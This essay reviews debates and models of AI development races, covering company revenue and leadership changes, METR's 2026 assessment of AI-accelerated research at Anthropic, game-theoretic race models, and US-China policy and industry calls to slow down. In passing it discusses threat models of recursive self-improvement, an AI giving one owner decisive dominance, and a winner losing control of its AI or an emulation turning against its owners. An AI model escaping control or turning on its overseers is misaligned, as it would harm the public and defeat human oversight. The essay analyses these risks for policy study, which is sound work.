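That objection is weaker now. In late 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI (quoted in Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Small investors can now read about the possibility before they buy. But Hanson was right about the industry. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's book, he complained that Miller had considered an economy of many emulations and a single super-intelligent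 AI, but never an economy of many AIs, which is much closer to what exists today.

### Revenue and first place

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. More revenue pays for more computing, as it does for the imaginary project in Shulman's post, though these companies sell their AI openly.

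The leader hasn't grown fastest, however. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year, while the smaller Anthropic's grew tenfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would catch up in a little over two years. This is roughly what you would expect from Miller's argument about firm B, although sales growth doesn't measure how easily either company raised money from investors. Todd adds that fierce competition from open-source models probably keeps prices below what the AI is worth to its users. If so, much of the gain goes to customers, and being first is worth less than Hanson's "exclusive rights" would be.

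First place in ability has also changed hands often. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and lists the models that set new records on it. Among models that don't reason at length before answering, the record went from OpenAI to Anthropic, Google, Anthropic, Google and back to OpenAI between May 2024 and February 2025, which is five changes in less than ten months. The list leaves out reasoning models, which were becoming important at the time, so another company could have had a longer lead in those. Still, the leads on this measure were much shorter than the year Hanson allowed.

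Those records date from before AI did much of the research. If Shulman was right, leads should get harder to close when it does.

### AI that speeds up its makers

In the fall of 2026, a METR team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research from the inside. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far on whether the feedback in Shulman's equation has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

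The size of the speed-up is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analyzed. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, or because its own models are too small a sample. The old pace was already fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as quickly in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models among the leading companies, so it looks more like Hanson's shared progress than one project's private advantage.

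Cotra estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting from AI for the overall pace of progress to double. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing stays fixed, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times the labor. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

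Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some colleagues disagreed with his modeling. Cotra's figure and Kwa's minimum are compatible, but too far apart for anyone to rely heavily on either.

Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved a tenfold gain by hiring any number of people, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person. This is a problem for Miller's firm B, whose investors can pay for more people and chips, because B also needs an AI as good as A's. It can rent the models that A sells to the public, but not the ones A keeps for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the evidence of acceleration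 is much weaker if you look only at Anthropic's public models. Yudkowsky's wholesale advantage therefore seems to exist, though outsiders don't know how large it is.

Experiments would also slow the feedback in Shulman's equation, which counts only researchers. If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge but research speed rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, as Cotra assumes, growth moves from the middle row of the table to the top one. The effect might be smaller for emulations, since many of the experiments would consist of running emulations, which would also get cheaper. For today's AI, Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

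A company that doubles its pace doesn't necessarily extend its lead. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and for a year the leader works at twice the old pace while the rival doesn't speed up. At the end of the year, the rival needs fifteen months to reach the leader's current position. If both double their pace, it needs only six weeks. To show that a lead was compounding, you would have to find that rivals were taking longer and longer to match the leader's capabilities, including those of its unreleased models. You would also expect the same company to stay in first place and investors to lose interest in the companies behind.

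METR's study covers one company, so it can't settle this question. METR also had to withhold most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals could still benefit from leaked information.

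## Would governments race, and would they neglect safety?

Miller was more worried about governments than about companies. He suspected that once cheap bots were obviously possible, governments would spend trillions on "bot Manhattan Projects", named after the American program that built the atomic bomb. Winning would be worth so much that each government would have a selfish reason "to not worry too much about bot friendliness".

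### Miller's prisoner's dilemma

Miller thought the US and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer neither defecting to both defecting. Here, defecting means taking big risks with friendliness to finish sooner. The table ranks the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American ranking first.

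| | China goes slow | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China goes slow, the US gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by going slow. If China races, the US gets 2 by racing and 1 by going slow. So the US races whatever China does, and China reasons the same way. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Promising each other to go slow doesn't help, because each does better by breaking the promise.

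Miller didn't explain what an unfriendly bot would be like. With an emulation, the danger might be a copy that goes mad or turns against its owners. A government in a hurry would do less testing for either. With learned AI, racing harms safety even if nobody decides to neglect it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of ability and draws people and AI labor away from that research.

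### When going slow is the better reply

Suppose instead that both countries fear a disaster so much that neither wants to race against a rival that has stopped. The 3s and 4s in the table then trade places, which turns the race into an assurance game. Each country now does best to go slow if the other does, though it still does best to race if the other races. Neither wants to cheat, so an agreement can last if each can check that the other is keeping it.

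Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when each game applies. In their model, the country that gets advanced AI first receives A and the other receives B. If one country rushes and the other doesn't, the careful one has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. Rushing by either country costs both of them c, the expected harm from a riskier AI. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if

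(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%, rushing against a careful rival raises your chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 24. You rush if c is less than 24, and would rather both be careful if it is more. But if your rival is rushing, you suffer c whatever you do, so you may as well rush too. A race therefore remains possible in this model however large the danger.

A blog post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, puts the dividing line in terms of the chance, p, that the winner loses control of its AI. If winning is worth W, a disaster costs D, and nothing happens if neither side builds, racing against a rival that has stopped pays only if

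p < W/(W + D)

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, p has to be below 50%. If it is nine times as bad, p has to be below 10%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose to the other side. Fear of a Chinese victory is a reason for the US to race if China is racing, but not if the US can see that China has stopped.

The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of disaster at 10% or more, and concludes that, given what such people believe, an agreement with China should be possible. But both governments would have to be worried. If one of them thinks the risk is 1%, it will race even if the other stops, and the other will then race too.

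Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks AI is powerful enough to be worth racing for should also be afraid of it. AI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improves too fast for rivals to catch up or intervene, and can overcome their nuclear deterrents. An AI like that is also the hardest kind to control. This is a good reply to someone who accepts both the advantage and the danger. But a government could believe in the advantage and not the danger, in which case Miller's table would accurately describe its thinking.

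The risk may also depend on how people build the machine. A project could choose a trustworthy person to emulate, but developers of learned AI can't be sure what goals training will produce. If emulations are safer for this reason, Miller's prisoner's dilemma fits emulation, the technology he was writing about, better than it fits the learned AI that people built instead.

### A lead long enough to go slow

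Miller saw only one way to avoid a dangerous race. He hoped the US would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to win and the US military would think it had time to go slow. But he doubted that "humanity will luck into this safe scenario", because China's economy was growing so quickly.

Miller's doubt is more reasonable because bots would take so long to become cheap: 25 years or more in his scenario, at the pace of Moore's law. An economy a third the size of another catches up in less than fifteen years if it grows 10% a year and the other grows 2%. A huge American lead on the day of the first bot could therefore disappear long before bots were worth using.

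*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how one state's lead affects both states' choices. Each state chooses to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause, since it will probably win anyway. But the state behind may then see its only chance to overtake and race harder. It gives up only if it, too, is sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe. So if the United States had a large lead, it might pause while China kept racing, which would fulfil only half of Miller's hope.

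Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more willing to pause when they aren't sure the technology is possible. This supports Miller's claim about expectations. An expensive first bot would be useless for work, but it would remove much of that doubt.

A long lead could also provoke an attack. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state that can't keep up might attack its rival's data centers or chip factories before the AI is finished, hoping to keep the war limited. The NonZero Newsletter gives the current American lead over China as an estimated seven months, and argues that if it grows as AI approaches the power to dominate everyone, China will have more reason to strike first.

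### Hanson's objection

When Hanson objected that there need not be a race, Miller brought up von Neumann, a very clever man and one of the founders of game theory, who thought a first strike on the Soviet Union made sense.

But governments don't always do what a strategist thinks is in their interest. The US didn't take von Neumann's advice. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and it let that monopoly end without going to war.

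Hanson's full answer, "Total Tech Wars", says that you can frame any conflict as a total war. If you believe the other side will accept nothing short of total victory, you won't cooperate with it and will put everything you have into growing and fighting. A total war, Hanson wrote, "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". You can also frame a new technology as a decisive battle against "them". Hanson accepted that brain emulation was the largest disruption he could foresee, but asked why it should lead to war when most big technologies don't.

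In the terms used above, Hanson was describing an assurance game, in which people fight because they expect others to fight and would stop if they expected peace. This is why he asked the others not to treat discussions of total war as strong evidence that anyone would wage one. If Miller's table is right, such restraint does no good, because each side races even when it is certain that the other won't.

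The two economists drew opposite conclusions from much the same scenario. Hanson thought the change could go fairly smoothly if scientists learned to scan and model brains well before computers were cheap enough, because emulations would then replace human workers gradually as costs fell, and people would have years in which they could adjust. Miller imagined a similar period but thought armies could use it to compete.

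Hanson added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races, because they overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. He may well be right, but that makes Miller's prediction more likely, because a government that overestimates the prize will race for it even if it isn't worth having.

### Three kinds of landscape

Yudkowsky answered that whether a technology is winner-take-all depends mainly on the technology, not on what people believe about it. He described three possibilities:

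| How the technology advances | If rivals keep their advances secret | If rivals share them |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Somewhat steeply | One pulls ahead and dominates | Nobody dominates |
| With sudden cliffs | One can dominate | One can still dominate |

Hanson's self-fulfilling war is possible only in the middle row, where the outcome depends on whether people share. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) probably belonged there, but that AI belonged in the bottom row. Hanson replied that you would need "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

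The lead among AI companies has changed often, which so far doesn't look like the bottom row. The bottom row is still possible, since a cliff might come only once AI does most of the research.

In "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do if a winner-take-all technology arrived. A singleton is a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be one machine or a world government. Hanson was wary of the war it might take to create one. Yudkowsky was more afraid of a world without one, in which everyone has to spend heavily on defense and nobody can stop the worst crimes. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought it was better to ask how to avoid the war, and mentioned binding agreements that the parties would enforce by inspecting source code or by continuous monitoring.

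Hanson's last point is hard to dismiss. If you announce that your AI will take over the world, others may attack you, even if your AI could never do it.

### How much safety a race costs

Five years after the debate, Shulman co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents a mathematical model of such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

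A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that ability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution:

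| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, though the effect can reverse if teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot. In that case, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. There may be more competitors than Miller's two militaries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aimed at human-level general AI, in 37 countries.

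Less enmity helps. With two teams that know everything about each other, halving it cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

The surprising result is that knowing rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this with a later model, in which teams that learn they are close compete harder, but teams that learn they are far apart can relax, as Miller hoped the US would.

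The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. They can't sign a treaty, decide not to build, or respond when a rival speeds up. No team thinks a disaster is worse than losing to its worst enemy, so the model leaves out the fear that turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The model's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the real risk, but it shows how sensible teams can cut their precautions even though none of them wants a disaster.

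*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI, each of which can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, a leader stops and waits for safety research to catch up, while a company that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what the companies expect of each other.

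In this model, secrecy is dangerous because a company that can hide its best systems for a while can build up a larger lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by cheating. The two models give different results because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't react to what they learn. Governments that watch each other for years can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably fits Miller's scenario better. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but think their results might also apply to the US and China.

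### What governments have done

In November 2024, a US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level general AI. Katzke and Futerman wrote the next month that the idea had not yet influenced policy much, and that policy aimed at a general technological lead over China. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI plan of July 2025 also stressed national leadership. The US has restricted exports and investment to hold back its competitors, and China has its own industrial policies. None of these is a government project to build superintelligence.

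Miller's figure of one trillion dollars was also very large. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US national income in its peak year, and the same share today would be about $120 billion. A single country would have to spend that much every year for about eight years to reach one trillion. So far, companies have led the spending that most resembles Miller's race. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence.

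In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman expected governments to use national security laws to take over any company with cheap emulations. He later doubted that any American or Chinese president "who understood the issues" would fail to do so. In late 2026, investors can still buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market. Shulman was writing about a company on the verge of an intelligence explosion, so this doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the US government either doesn't think Anthropic has reached that point or thinks it can get what it wants without owning the company.

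It is harder to tell whether China's government has the same goal, since Alibaba's plan is a company's plan. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "under human control" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In November he called for cooperation on safety, while President Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains if the leading country slows down, so it would have reason to say these things in Miller's dilemma too.

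The United States and China reached no binding agreement on AI at the September summit, but they agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. The channel is useful, but it is little evidence against a race, because even rivals racing at full speed want to keep an accident from starting a war.

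### Slowing down without an agreement

Calls to slow down have come mostly from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

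These calls fit a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would like everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone, so it asks for a rule that binds them all. The law that Amodei proposed in November also fits. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A company that slows down alone or moves researchers to safety work is harder to explain, because it would do neither in a strict prisoner's dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym quotes his explanation that this is a long time when American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A reader comments below the quotation that Anthropic is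 also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe.

Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government rules could mainly protect the leading companies' profits. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days and that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't think the company had given up much.

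The delay is also weak evidence about how governments would behave. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay doesn't end it. He still opposes a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is a smaller version of what Miller hoped for, in which the leader slows down only as much as its lead allows.

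Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues this isn't nearly enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which the US can't get without China's agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate with China. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US go as slowly as it could without losing.
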